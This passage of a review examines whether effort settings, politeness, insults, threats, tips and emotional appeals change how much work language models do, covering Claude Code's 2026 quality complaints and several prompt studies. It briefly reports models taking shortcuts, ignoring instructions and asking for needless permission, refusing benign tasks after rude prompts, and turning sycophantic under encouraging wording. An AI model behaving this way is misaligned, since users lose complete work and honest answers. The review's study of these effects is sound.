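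At least one official prompt still uses capitals. The Decoder's *OpenAI publishes prompting guide for GPT-5.1* reproduces a sample that begins "You MUST plan extensively before each function call". OpenAI intended it for a mode in which the model does no separate reasoning before it answers. When such reasoning is switched on, instructions like "think step by step" are "rituals that frontier models don't need", according to Anthropic's *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform*, because they can add unnecessary tokens to the reasoning the model already does.

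### Effort settings and phrases with a documented effect

Developers can now request more work with a *reasoning-effort setting*. Many recent models write out reasoning before or between the parts of their answer, and the setting influences how much they write. GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, has five levels: low, medium (the default), high, xhigh and max.

Hallie (2026), in *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, explains how effort levels work in Anthropic's coding assistant. The software sends the chosen level to the model with the prompt, and the model has learned in training to behave differently at each level. At a higher level, it reads more files, checks more of its work and gets further through a long task before returning to the user. At a lower level, it is more likely to ask for missing information than to look for it. Hallie recommends raising the level if Claude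 skipped a file or gave up on reorganising code partway through, and choosing a larger model if it did all the work but still got the answer wrong. People drew the same distinction between behaviour and capability in 2023.

More tokens mean more computation. In an example from Hallie, the same prompt produces about seven times as many tokens at high effort as at low effort.

The effort level reaches the model as part of its input, just as the words "I'll tip you $200" do, but Anthropic trained Claude to do more work at a higher level and can measure whether Claude does. None of the guides mentions training that connects a promised payment with more work. Any such link would be a by-product of training and may differ between models or tasks, which would fit the scattered results of the early tests.

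Some phrases also have a documented effect because the product's software responds to them. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used a *router*, a program that sent each message either to a fast model or to a slower one that reasoned first. Its choice depended partly on whether the user explicitly asked for more thought, for example with "think hard about this", so the phrase could change which model answered.

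The word "ultrathink" in Claude Code was an even clearer case. Its effect depended on the version of the software. Decode Claude shows a simplified version of the program, which searched the prompt for the word and, if the word was there, allowed the model up to 31,999 tokens of reasoning. An unrecognised synonym would not have triggered this. Anthropic retired the keyword in January 2026 because reasoning was now on by default, then brought it back a few months later.

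Effort levels do not guarantee a number of tokens, and a model may still answer an easy question briefly at a high level. Anthropic's *為 Claude Fable 5.1 撰寫提示*, the Chinese edition of its guide to that model, says that the same level can mean a different amount of thinking on different models. On Claude Opus 5, lowering the effort level doesn't reliably shorten the answer, so Anthropic advises asking for a concise one instead. On Claude Fable 5.2, the company found that instructions could not replace the effort setting, because telling the model to answer without deliberating did not stop it from reasoning at medium effort and above.

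Anyone testing a workaround also has to keep the effort level the same in both conditions. Anthropic suggests that ordinary users compare effort levels by running a familiar task at the default level and again one level lower, then comparing the time taken, the completeness of the answer and how much they had to revise. OpenAI tells developers to remove the temperature setting from requests to GPT-6 when reasoning is on, so testers can no longer reduce sampling variation by lowering the temperature and have to rely on repeated runs.

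### Complaints in 2025 and 2026

Complaints about performance returned with GPT-5, as the title of *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* indicates. The router was a new cause of uneven effort because it could send two similar questions to different models. ChatGPT also switched to smaller versions once a user reached a usage limit.

The best-documented case since 2023 is Claude Code in the spring of 2026. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that many developers found Claude taking inappropriate shortcuts and ignoring instructions. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, published an analysis of how its behaviour had changed between late February and early March. Claude had previously read several files before making a change, but later it tended to start editing right away. It also stopped too early and asked for unnecessary permission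 more often. Laurenzo linked these changes to less reasoning.

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that the analysis probably misread some of the data, because Anthropic had stopped displaying the full reasoning to users. But he confirmed that the company had lowered the default effort level from high to medium. On 23 April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* listed three causes of the complaints:

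| Dates in 2026 | What Anthropic changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Reduced the default effort from high to medium | Users found Claude Code less intelligent |
| 26 March to 10 April | Tried to clear old reasoning once from sessions left idle for over an hour, but a bug cleared it again on every turn | Claude became forgetful and repetitive |
| 16 to 20 April | Added length limits to the system prompt, including 100 words for most final responses | Scores fell by 3% on one evaluation |

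Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, concluded that the complaints were "grounded in real problems" with the software around the models rather than the models themselves. Anthropic's explanation is much more useful than OpenAI's 2023 statements because it includes specific changes and dates that outsiders can compare with their own records.

Laurenzo saw the change begin in late February, before Anthropic lowered the default effort, so the lower default does not fully explain it. A system introduced in early February, which lets Claude decide how much to reason about each task, may have contributed, though the company did not include it among the causes.

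Some users responded by raising the effort level themselves. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, set it to the maximum and still found Claude "extremely sloppy" over two weeks. If this was in early April, as the date of Nolan's article suggests, the bug could be the reason. A higher setting would have undone the change to the default, but neither it nor a tip or plea could have restored reasoning that the software kept deleting.

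Many users suspected that Anthropic was saving computing power, as some had suspected of OpenAI in 2023. Anthropic denied that it degrades its models to cope with demand. It said it had lowered the default because Claude sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen, and because users were reaching their usage limits. The change did save tokens, so the users were partly right, whatever Anthropic's motive. Anthropic announced the new default in a message inside the program, but most users left the setting at medium.

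Its own tests did not catch the problems at first. The length limits had passed several weeks of internal testing before a broader set of evaluations showed the 3% drop. A drop of this size is hard to detect. If a model completes about half of its tasks and the drop is three percentage points, the rule of thumb for sample size gives

$$n\approx 16\left(\frac{0.5}{0.03}\right)^2\approx 4{,}400$$

attempts with each version of the system prompt, or fewer if both versions get the same tasks. Users who judge by a week of ordinary work have even less chance of noticing a drop of three points, so the lower effort level and the bug probably caused most of the complaints.

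Later complaints were less consistent. The AI Downside's *‘Gotten Lazy’* (2026), a collection of Reddit posts from late August, includes users who said that the search assistant Perplexity had "gotten lazy" and that Claude had become terse. Two days earlier, The AI Downside's *‘It Answers in Poetry Now’* (2026) had collected complaints that Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT were too wordy from users, some of whom were going back to older models. The posts were selected because they were complaints, so they can't show how common either problem was, only that people still disagreed about how long a good answer should be.

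### Calling yourself lazy to get less

In 2026 a workaround for getting shorter answers attracted some attention. TechRadar's *I told ChatGPT there was an 'extremely lazy person' here* recommends putting that phrase in the middle of a question. A question about cooking pasta normally produced steps with timings, water ratios and seasoning advice. With the phrase added, ChatGPT gave one line of brief instructions and told the cook to taste the pasta until it was no longer crunchy. A request for help planning a workday usually produced a schedule in hourly blocks, but with the phrase added, ChatGPT answered, "Pick three things, do them first, ignore everything else until done."

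Hong, writing for the Korean outlet DigitalToday, soon recommended the trick with the same two examples and no new test. The evidence is therefore a few answers from one journalist, without repeated runs or a comparison with a plain request such as "Answer in one sentence", which might have worked just as well.

The phrase gives the model a hint about the kind of answer the user wants, as a disability claim does. But the short answers did not always serve the same purpose as the long ones. The pasta instructions are enough to make dinner, but the advice about three things is no longer a plan for the day, and a user who needed a schedule would call it lazy.

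For shorter answers, OpenAI recommends using its verbosity setting, which is separate from reasoning effort, and stating what the answer must contain. Its sample prompt instructs the model to give the conclusion first, then the evidence, any important caveat and the next step, and to cut introductions and repetition first. The "lazy person" prompt leaves the choice of what to keep and what to cut to the model.

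## Polite, rude and threatening prompts, 2024 to 2026

Anthropic's advice to soften aggressive wording mostly concerned commands about tools. Since early 2024, researchers have also studied whether courtesy, insults or threats change a chatbot's answers in general, and their results conflict. Rude prompts did badly in the first large study and best in a small one from 2025, and in later work the outcome depended on the model. Most of the differences were small, and some of the larger ones came from prompts that changed more than the tone.

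### Eight levels of politeness in three languages

In *Should We Respect LLMs?* (2024), Yin, Wang and colleagues wrote prompts at eight levels of politeness in English, Chinese and Japanese, and had native speakers rank them to check the order. The politest English prompt for exam questions began "Could you please answer the question below?" The rudest called the model a "scum bag" and added, "you know what will happen if I see any reasons."

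The English test had 5,700 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at five of the eight levels. The last column is for Llama 2 70B without post-training.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 70B, chat version | Llama 2 70B, no post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 8, politest | 60.0 | 75.8 | 55.1 | 54.7 |
| Level 4, plain instruction | 57.9 | 79.1 | 51.7 | 52.3 |
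| Level 3, formal order | 59.4 | 73.9 | 49.0 | 53.5 |
| Level 2, blunt order | 57.1 | 76.6 | 51.3 | 54.1 |
| Level 1, insult and threat | 51.9 | 76.5 | 28.4 | 51.2 |

With the insult and threat, the chat version of Llama 2 fell almost to the 25% expected from guessing on the exam questions, while the version without post-training lost only a few points. The chat version's low score may partly reflect refusals rather than wrong answers. In another test, where the models had to label sentences as positive, neutral or negative, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 often refused after the rudest English prompt.

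GPT-4 showed no such trend. It scored slightly higher with the insult than with the politest prompt, and it did worst with "You are required to answer the question down below", which is not insulting. With 5,700 questions, the 5.2-point gap between this order and the plain instruction is too large to be chance. But each level had only one phrasing, so the cause could be the tone or the particular words. In Japanese, GPT-3.5 did best with the second-rudest prompt and worst with the rudest.

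The researchers also had the models summarise news articles and measured the length of the summaries. GPT-4's English summaries averaged 68 words after the politest prompt and 59 after the plain one. The politest prompt also set a looser limit, which could easily account for the nine extra words. In it, the researchers told the model to "feel free" to write two or three sentences and that it didn't "need to" write more. Their plain prompt included the instruction "Don't write longer than that."

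The rudest prompt included a threat against exceeding the length limit. With it, GPT-4's Chinese summaries shrank to 96 characters, from 133 with the politest prompt, but GPT-3.5's Japanese summaries grew from 131 characters to 188, the longest that model produced in Japanese.

Yin and colleagues concluded that impolite prompts often hurt performance and that very polite ones don't reliably help. The finding about impolite prompts rests largely on the rudest one. Without it, GPT-3.5's English scores differ by no more than three points.

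### "Please", "I order you" and a kidnapping threat

In March 2025, Meincke and colleagues compared "Please" with "I order you", a much milder contrast. In the test described earlier, they asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each question 100 times and used three standards for passing it: 100 right answers, at least 90, or at least 51. Only one of the six comparisons between the two openings was significant. At the lowest standard, GPT-4o mini passed 6.6 percentage points more questions with "Please" (p = 0.006). GPT-4o passed 4.0 points more with "I order you" at the same standard, and showed no difference at the strictest one.

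Politeness helped on some questions and hurt on others, by more than chance would explain. For GPT-4o, the ten largest differences in each direction were all at least 22 points, with p-values below 0.01. Chance alone would produce about two such p-values among 198 questions. The researchers could not explain which questions favoured which opening, so a user cannot tell in advance which one will work better.

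Two months later, in an interview on 20 May 2025, Google co-founder Sergey Brin made the best-known version of the claim about threats. He said that all models "tend to do better if you threaten them", even with physical violence, and that people in AI rarely talk about this because it feels weird. His example was a threat to kidnap the model. Windows Central's *I'm going to kidnap you* presented this as an interesting way to get the most out of chatbots.

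Brin cited no test, and the conversation around his remark offers little support for it. According to The Singju Post's *Transcript of Sergey Brin's Interview at All-In Live from Miami* (2025), the interviewer had asked Google's Gemini for the number of motor-racing deaths per mile driven. Gemini first said this would be very hard, but when told it could take its "best shot", it worked out an estimate by assuming 100 practice miles for every mile raced. Permission to estimate led to a fuller answer, but it is a useful instruction and involves no threat. Brin introduced his kidnapping example with the word "historically", so he may have had older models in mind. Woolf's tests of threats in 2024 had been inconclusive.

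### Two questions out of fifty

The claim that rudeness works got its most striking numbers in October 2025. Dobariya and Kumar (2025), in *Mind Your Tone*, tested GPT-4o on 50 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, science and history. They put each question in five tones, from "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" to "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" Accuracy rose steadily with rudeness, from 80.8% for very polite prompts to 84.8% for very rude ones. On a test of this size, the difference is

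$$(0.848-0.808)\times 50 = 2 \text{ questions.}$$

Dobariya and Kumar reported that this difference was highly significant, but their t-test compared ten runs of the same 50 questions in one tone with ten runs in another. The scores hardly varied within each tone. GPT-4o got 40 or 41 questions right in every very polite run and 41 to 43 in every very rude one. The t-test therefore shows convincingly that GPT-4o would again get about two more of these 50 questions right with very rude prompts than with very polite ones, but it doesn't show that the difference would hold for other questions.

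It can't show that rudeness would help with other questions, because every run used the same 50. To generalise, the researchers would have had to compare the tones across questions. Suppose, as a simplification, that two questions changed from wrong to right with the rude prompt and no others changed. If tone has no general effect, each of these questions was equally likely to favour either tone, and the chance that both favour the same one is

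$$2\times\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 = 0.5.$$

A result like this would occur by chance half the time. If more than two questions changed, some in each direction, a net gain of two is even weaker evidence.

The prompts were also less rude than their label suggests, because every one, including the insulting ones, contained the sentence "Please answer this multiple-choice question." ChatGPT's Deep Research feature had written both the questions and the answers used for marking, so an error in the answer key could shift a result this small. Dobariya and Kumar named the small set of questions and the focus on one model as limitations.

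They ran the same 50 questions again in February 2026 and published the results in a follow-up, Dobariya and Kumar (2026), in *Mind Your Tone*, which has a different subtitle. The steady rise had disappeared:

| Tone | GPT-4o, 2025 paper | GPT-4o, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Very polite | 80.8% | 82.2% |
| Polite | 81.4% | 81.8% |
| Neutral | 82.2% | 80.4% |
| Rude | 82.8% | 80.6% |
| Very rude | 84.8% | 82.6% |

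Very rude prompts still scored highest, but their lead over very polite ones was now a fifth of a question. Dobariya and Kumar described GPT-4o's sensitivity to tone on this set as "weak / noisy".

### More questions and more models

Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, tested a very polite and a very rude sentence from the 50-question study on 1,446 questions in six subjects. They used GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Meta's Llama 4 Scout, with ten runs per question. They averaged the runs for each question before comparing the tones across questions, so their margins of error reflect the number of questions.

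Six subjects, three models and three pairs of tones give 54 comparisons, of which four were statistically significant. In philosophy, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Scout each did about three points better with neutral prompts than with very rude ones, and GPT-4o mini also did about two points better with neutral prompts than with very polite ones. In professional law, Llama 4 Scout did about two points better with neutral prompts than with very rude ones. At the usual 0.05 level, chance alone would produce about 2.7 significant results among 54, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons.

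When Cai and colleagues pooled the three science subjects and the three humanities subjects, 15 of the 18 remaining comparisons were not significant and every difference was under two points. They concluded that tone effects become negligible in mixed use. That is reasonable for the other two models but slightly too strong for Llama 4 Scout, which scored 1.9 points lower on the pooled humanities questions with very rude prompts than with neutral ones. A rough calculation from the published margin of error suggests that this result would remain significant after a correction for 18 comparisons. The 50-question study found an effect in the opposite direction.

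The May 2026 follow-up by Dobariya and Kumar also included a larger test, with ten MMLU questions from each of 57 subjects, and added flattering and threatening prompts. One threat was "If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you." OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5 nano got their best scores with no added sentence. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best with threats, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite did best with polite prompts.

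Threats lowered GPT-5 nano's score by 11 points, or about 63 of the 570 questions, and flattery lowered Flash Lite's by 10 points. Effects this large are hard to dismiss. The smaller set of 50 questions was misleading for Flash Lite, since very rude prompts raised its score by eight points over neutral ones on that set but lowered it by about four on the 570.

Threats raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by only 1.3 points, or between seven and eight questions, and this is the result that best fits Brin's claim. The significance test for this model again compared runs, not questions. In a comparison across questions, a net gain of eight would be significant only if about 12 or fewer answers had changed between right and wrong. The number was probably higher, because Dobariya and Kumar found that tone affected this model's scores in 39 of the 57 subjects.

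In July, the same two researchers published another test with 570 MMLU questions and the same four models, Kumar and Dobariya (2026), in *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*. This time they told the models to write out their reasoning before answering. The effect of a threat changed direction on three of the four:

| Model | Neutral, May | Threatening, May | Neutral, July | Threatening, July |
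|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 79.3% | 87.8% | 88.7% |
| GPT-5 nano | 82.4% | 71.2% | 86.4% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4% | 90.7% | 90.1% | 88.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 70.9% | 64.2% | 88.2% | 87.0% |

Between the May and July tests, neutral prompts went from best to worst of the seven tones on GPT-4o, and from worst to best on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The request for reasoning was not the only change. The new threat demanded an instant answer and warned the model that its "environment will be wiped". The neutral prompt, which was only the question in May, now included its own instruction. Google's models also had their separate hidden reasoning switched off. Any of these changes could have reversed the results. A user who started threatening Gemini 2.5 Flash because of the May results would have gotten less accurate answers than with a neutral prompt under the July conditions.

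The written reasoning probably mattered much more than the tone. Flash Lite's neutral score was 17 points higher in July than in May, a bigger gap than between any two tones in either test.

### Longer answers, shortcuts and missing work

Kumar and Dobariya focused on answer length in July because developers pay for each token a model writes. Tone seemed to affect length a lot. GPT-4o averaged 223 tokens with rude prompts and 291 with flattering ones, while Flash Lite ranged from 1,222 with neutral prompts to 2,195 with polite ones. The researchers kept the added sentences similar in length, but the sentences made different requests. The rude one was "Do not waste my time or give any extra text", followed by an order to answer immediately, so GPT-4o may have written short answers because it was told to. Testing a polite request for a brief answer would have helped separate the effect of tone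 from that of the instruction.

The threat also demanded an instant answer, yet both Gemini models wrote longer ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 18% more than with the neutral prompt and Flash Lite 31% more, and both were less accurate. Anyone who judged the threat by length alone, as Vogel had judged the $200 tip, would have thought it worked.

A few of the July answers come close to the laziness users complained about. Kumar and Dobariya looked at 25 questions that Flash Lite got wrong with the rude prompt and right with the neutral one. In about 20 of them, it chose a plausible wrong option, often after a shortcut in its reasoning. With the neutral prompt, it tended to check the options again at the end. On a business ethics question with some information missing, the model wrote 126 tokens with the rude prompt and answered "Cannot be determined". With the neutral prompt, it wrote 974 tokens,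 worked out what the missing statement probably was and chose the right answer.

These cases suggest that the rude prompt reduced the effort Flash Lite put into some questions, though the order to hurry may have had that effect without the rudeness. The cases also include only questions where the rude prompt did worse. The two overall scores differ by only 17 questions, so Flash Lite must have answered about eight others correctly with the rude prompt and incorrectly with the neutral one.

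One large study did use open-ended requests, such as explaining quantum entanglement. For *No Universal Courtesy*, Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026) collected 22,500 answers from five models in English, Hindi and Spanish. The best tone depended on both the model and the language. In English, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest with friendly requests, while GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek's chat model scored highest with plain commands. Llama 3 did best with taunts such as "Seriously? You don't already know how quantum entanglement works? Explain it." In Spanish, all five models scored highest with this kind of taunt.

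Mehta and colleagues reported that politeness improved quality by up to 11%. This figure seems to come from comparing Llama 3's English answers after a polite earlier conversation with those after a rude one. But when they compared the tone of the request itself in English, plain commands scored highest, averaging 0.628 out of 1 across the five models, and friendly requests scored lowest, at 0.595.

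Those scores are a poor measure of completeness. Each is an average of eight automatic measures, including grammar, readability and how smoothly one sentence follows another, but none of the eight tests whether the model covered everything in the request. The conciseness measure divides the number of distinct ideas by the number of tokens, so a model could lose points for writing out a long table in full.

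The multiple-choice tests resemble the complaints of 2023 even less. In the October 2025 study and in Cai and colleagues' tests, the model had to reply with one letter and was told not to explain, so it had nothing to abbreviate. None of the tone studies described here measured how much a model left out when it had 300 lines of code to move or 15 rows of data to fill in. Their results therefore don't show whether "please", an insult or a threat would get a model to write the actual code instead of a placeholder.

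## Emotional appeals, stakes and payment retested on newer models

In 2026, researchers also retested the emotional appeals, claims about stakes and offers of payment that users had tried in 2023, this time on models released after GPT-4 Turbo. Some measured how long or thorough the answers were, and two studies dealt entirely with programming, so this work is closer to the original complaints than the multiple-choice tests of tone.

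### Six emotions on six benchmarks

EmotionPrompt's sentences mostly told the model how to approach a task. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, an April 2026 study from Harvard and Bryn Mawr College, tested sentences about the user's feelings. For each question, GPT-4o wrote a remark of five to eight words expressing happiness, surprise, fear, sadness, disgust or anger, such as "I'm seriously freaking out about this decision!" The researchers put the remark before the question and changed nothing else.

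The researchers tested Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3.2 at temperature zero on six benchmarks, which covered school maths, mixed reasoning problems, medical exams, reading comprehension, common sense and social situations. Most changes in accuracy were close to zero. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K's maths problems, on which the researchers also tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS. The ranges cover the results for the six emotions.

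| Model | No emotion | Emotional remark before the question | Question paraphrased with emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 95.0 | 94.6–95.4 | 88.4–93.5 |
| GPT-OSS | 94.7 | 92.9–94.9 | 87.0–92.2 |
| Llama 3.3 | 95.0 | 94.6–95.1 | 87.2–93.3 |
| Qwen3 | 93.9 | 93.7–94.2 | 86.7–92.7 |

An angry remark had the largest effect, lowering GPT-OSS's score by 1.8 percentage points, or about 24 of the 1,319 problems. Moving the remark to the middle or end of the question made little difference. Paraphrasing the question lowered scores far more, but the emotion may not be the cause, because a paraphrase can blur a detail that the solution depends on.

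Accuracy varied most on SocialIQA, a set of questions about how people behave and feel in everyday situations. The same emotion could raise one model's accuracy and lower another's, and no emotion was consistently best. The researchers suggest that emotional context interferes more when the task is about other people's intentions. A model might, for example, treat the user's sadness as a clue to the feelings of someone in the question.

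Stronger emotional wording made little difference. On medical questions, the researchers tested "I am afraid", "I am very afraid" and "I am extremely afraid", with equivalent sentences for the other emotions. Accuracy fell slightly overall as the intensity rose, but for some emotions it stayed flat or recovered at the highest intensity.

They also checked whether GPT-4o's remarks were too artificial to work. Four graduate students wrote their own remarks for 250 medical questions, of which 219 had a usable answer key. Qwen3-14B scored about the same with the students' remarks as with GPT-4o's. Each question is worth almost half a percentage point, so small differences could have gone unnoticed, but the students' remarks clearly did not have a much larger effect than GPT-4o's.

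### Choosing an emotion for each question

An average near zero could hide useful effects if fear helped on some questions and anger on others. The researchers built a method called EmotionRL to look for such differences. It starts by running the model on every training question six times, once with each emotion, and recording 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For question *i*, it then turns the result *r* for each emotion *k* into a target weight:

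$$w_i^{(k)}=\frac{\exp\left(r_i^{(k)}-\bar r_i\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{6}\exp\left(r_i^{(j)}-\bar r_i\right)}$$

The mean of the six results, r̄, cancels out, so an emotion that led to a right answer gets about 2.7 times the weight of one that led to a wrong answer. If only fear and anger led to right answers, each gets 0.29 and the other four get 0.11 each. If all six led to right answers or all six led to wrong ones, each gets one sixth, so the question gives no reason to prefer any of them.

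Next, a small neural network learns to predict these weights from a list of numbers that represents the question's meaning. For a new question, EmotionRL picks the emotion with the highest predicted weight, adds the matching remark and sends the prompt once to the answering model, which stays unchanged throughout.

The researchers tested EmotionRL on the five benchmarks that have a standard training set. It matched or beat the average of the six fixed emotions on all five and removed the losses that fixed emotions had caused on several of them. The researchers describe its gains as modest.

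This is a much fairer procedure than the one behind EmotionPrompt's headline figures, which came from picking the best sentence for each task after scoring the test answers. EmotionRL chooses an emotion before the model answers, on questions it did not train on, so a lucky test score cannot decide the choice. Comparing it with the average emotion is still lenient. If happiness were slightly better than the other emotions on every question, a rule that always chose happiness would also beat the average, without adapting to the question. A stricter test would compare EmotionRL with the single emotion that did best in training, used on every test question. EmotionRL also cannot leave the emotion out, which may often be the best choice.

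### A bonus, a reward and a loss

Economists have tested offers of payment on a much larger set of models. Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, gave 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic eight tasks that researchers use to measure how hard people work for money, such as adding three numbers, solving a small Sudoku and counting the zeros in a table of 150 digits. One prompt promised a bonus of $0.50 for each correct answer, another stated that there was no payment, and a third didn't mention money. Two more prompts told the model that it was a human participant, one with the bonus and one without.

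Average accuracy was 68.6% with the bonus, 68.1% when the prompt said there was no payment, and 68.5% with neither. Telling the models they were human gave 68.6% with or without the bonus. Each figure is based on 3,680 answers, so an average gain of much more than two points would probably have shown up.

Belotti and colleagues explain this by arguing that a language model is always at maximum effort, because every prompt triggers a fixed computation. The computation is fixed for each token, but the number of tokens can vary, particularly in models that reason before answering. The researchers compared the conditions only on accuracy, so their results don't show whether the bonus changed how much the models wrote.

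Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) measured answer length in *Motivation in Large Language Models*. They gave five models 1,305 tasks, from writing stories to explaining code, and placed one of ten motivating or discouraging sentences before the task. One sentence promised a $1,000 reward for completing the task successfully, and another framed the money as a loss. GPT-4o rated every answer from 1 to 7 for "effort and engagement", with 7 reserved for exceptionally detailed and thorough answers. The table shows changes in length relative to the same task with no added sentence.

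| Model | Length with reward | Length with loss | Effort rating: plain, reward, loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −10% | +17% | 5.83, 5.58, 5.83 |
| GPT-4o mini | −1% | +7% | 5.70, 5.62, 5.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −14% | −8% | 5.49, 5.20, 4.89 |
| Mistral 7B | −3% | +4% | 5.28, 5.20, 5.29 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +9% | +11% | 5.80, 5.89, 5.92 |

GPT-4o's answers became 10% shorter with the reward, whereas Vogel had found that GPT-4 Turbo's answers were 11% longer with a $200 tip. The models, tasks and wording all differed. Vogel offered the tip for "a perfect solution", while Nahum and colleagues asked only for successful completion. The difference in wording fits the suspicion that the request for perfection, rather than the money, had lengthened Vogel's answers.

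The reward worked roughly as users had hoped only on Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose answers became longer and looked more thorough, but its overall quality score fell from 5.46 to 5.37. The researchers cut off every answer at 1,000 tokens, and Gemini's averaged 830 with the reward, so the longer answers may have hit the limit more often. Neither money sentence raised overall quality on any of the five models.

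Discouraging sentences had more consistent effects. One that described the task as meaningless shortened answers by 9% to 40%. Another told the model that "there is no point in trying hard", which shortened answers by 6% to 18%. That sentence is close to an instruction to do less, and the models may have followed it as one.

Nahum and colleagues also asked the models to rate their own motivation. Across tasks, higher ratings went with somewhat better answers, and the researchers conclude that motivation is a coherent way to describe what the models do. But prompts that raised the rating did not always improve the answers. GPT-4o rated its motivation at 82 out of 100 on average for the plain tasks and 92 when the prompt promised $1,000, yet with the reward it wrote less and its answers scored lower.

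The study provides limited evidence about laziness. Of its 1,305 tasks, 83 are repetitive or exhaustive, the kind most likely to provoke a lazy answer, but the published comparison pools them with the rest. GPT-4o was also both a test subject and the judge.

### Lives at stake and a plain request to do well

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether a stakes claim works better when the model seems to favour the promised outcome. They first had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving one animal species or another, and used each model's choices to rank the outcomes. The rankings predicted new choices with 94% accuracy.

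Then they asked the models for persuasive essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. The prompt described each task as a competition and said a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. Half the prompts used an outcome from the top third of that model's ranking, and half used one from the bottom third. Three language models judged the pairs of responses without seeing the promised outcome.

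Excluding ties, entries written for a favoured outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable gain. Models wrote no better with 1,000 human lives at stake than in a competition with nothing at stake. Zhou and Ackerman repeated the essay test with reasoning switched on and got the same result.

However, the models could write better entries. When Zhou and Ackerman told them that the competition was important and that they needed to perform well, the new entries won 76.8% of the time, with a reliable gain in 25 of the 28 combinations. The new essays were an average of 17 words longer, and the failure reports 66 words longer. The reports also described the damage more specifically and proposed more concrete remedies, so at least some of the added text was useful.

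Zhou and Ackerman call this a direct instruction to make an effort, but it also raises the stakes by calling the competition important. In that respect it resembles the EmotionPrompt sentence that says the user's career depends on the answer. The experiment can't separate the effects of the two parts, but it suggests that a promised consequence is a poor substitute for telling the model to do well. The judges also tended to prefer longer entries, which may account for part of the 76.8%.

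### Appeals in programming tasks

None of those studies showed separately how the appeals affected code, though many of the original complaints were about code. Deaconu, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do Influence Tactics Matter?*, turned seven tactics people use to influence colleagues into prompts for programming tasks. One resembles a tip offer but promises credit and a place in the project's records instead of money. Another describes the task as critical to the system's stability, and a third asks for a personal favour from "a really good friend". The rest use inspiration, praise, official policy or threats.

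The study tested five models with downloadable weights, including Llama 3.3 70B and a version of DeepSeek R1, on two benchmarks. One was LiveCodeBench, which has 1,055 self-contained problems like those in programming contests. The other was a set of 485 real software bugs from SWE-bench Verified. A solution counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its task.

On the contest problems, the threats lowered correctness compared with the plain request, and none of the other appeals made a significant difference. On the real software faults, no appeal changed correctness significantly. An appeal that prevented many omissions would probably have raised correctness noticeably, because a placeholder normally fails tests that need working code. But the researchers did not count omissions, and the models may rarely have left code out. Many attempts failed for more basic reasons. For example,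 only 28% of the smallest model's answers to the software faults produced valid Python.

None of the appeals changed the amount of code on the contest problems. Threats led to longer code for the software faults, but Deaconu and colleagues measured length there only for solutions that had passed the tests. The shorter solutions from the plain prompt had also passed, so the extra lines probably did not fill in missing work.

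*Trust Over Fear* (WUJI, 2026) reports a much bigger effect from encouragement. WUJI, an independent researcher, had Claude Sonnet 4 investigate nine real problems in a program of about 3,000 lines. The model worked as an agent, so it could read files and choose what to look at next. One system prompt expressed trust in the model's ability and judgement, another used threats such as "Passive = fired", and a third condition added nothing. The table gives averages over five runs, each covering all nine problems. A hidden fault is one that the task description did not mention.

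| System prompt | Steps in the investigation | Hidden faults found |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 27.6 | 38.6 |
| Threats | 30.8 | 42.4 |
| Trust | 48.0 | 48.2 |

Agents given the trust prompt took 74% more steps and found 25% more hidden faults than those in the plain condition. Both differences were statistically significant, but the gains from threats were not. Steps and hidden faults found are better measures of effort than word counts, because an agent that opens one file and stops has done less of the job than one that traces the fault to its origin.

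But the trust prompt also contained a five-step debugging method and instructions to check assumptions and exhaust the options, so any competent checklist might have produced the same extra steps. WUJI wrote the trust prompt, chose the nine problems and decided which faults counted as hidden. A more basic problem is that an earlier experiment in the same paper lists 51 hidden faults for the trust prompt but only 33 faults in total, although the total is supposed to include the hidden ones.

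### Flattery and other side effects

A workaround that gets a fuller answer may also make the answer less honest. Patel, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity in Shaping Large Language Model Behavior*, using sentences that expressed joy, encouragement, anger or insecurity. They wrote 17 sentences and had GPT-4o mini, the model they were testing, write 415 more at intensities from 1 to 10. They concluded that positive wording made the model's answers more accurate and less toxic, but also more sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with or flattered the user too readily.

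The gains in accuracy were small. The best result came from human-written encouraging sentences, which raised accuracy from 91% to 93%. That gain could easily be noise, because the study's eight baseline scores ranged from 89% to 93% without any emotional sentence in the prompts. The published scores also combine all the intensities, so they don't show whether stronger wording had more effect.

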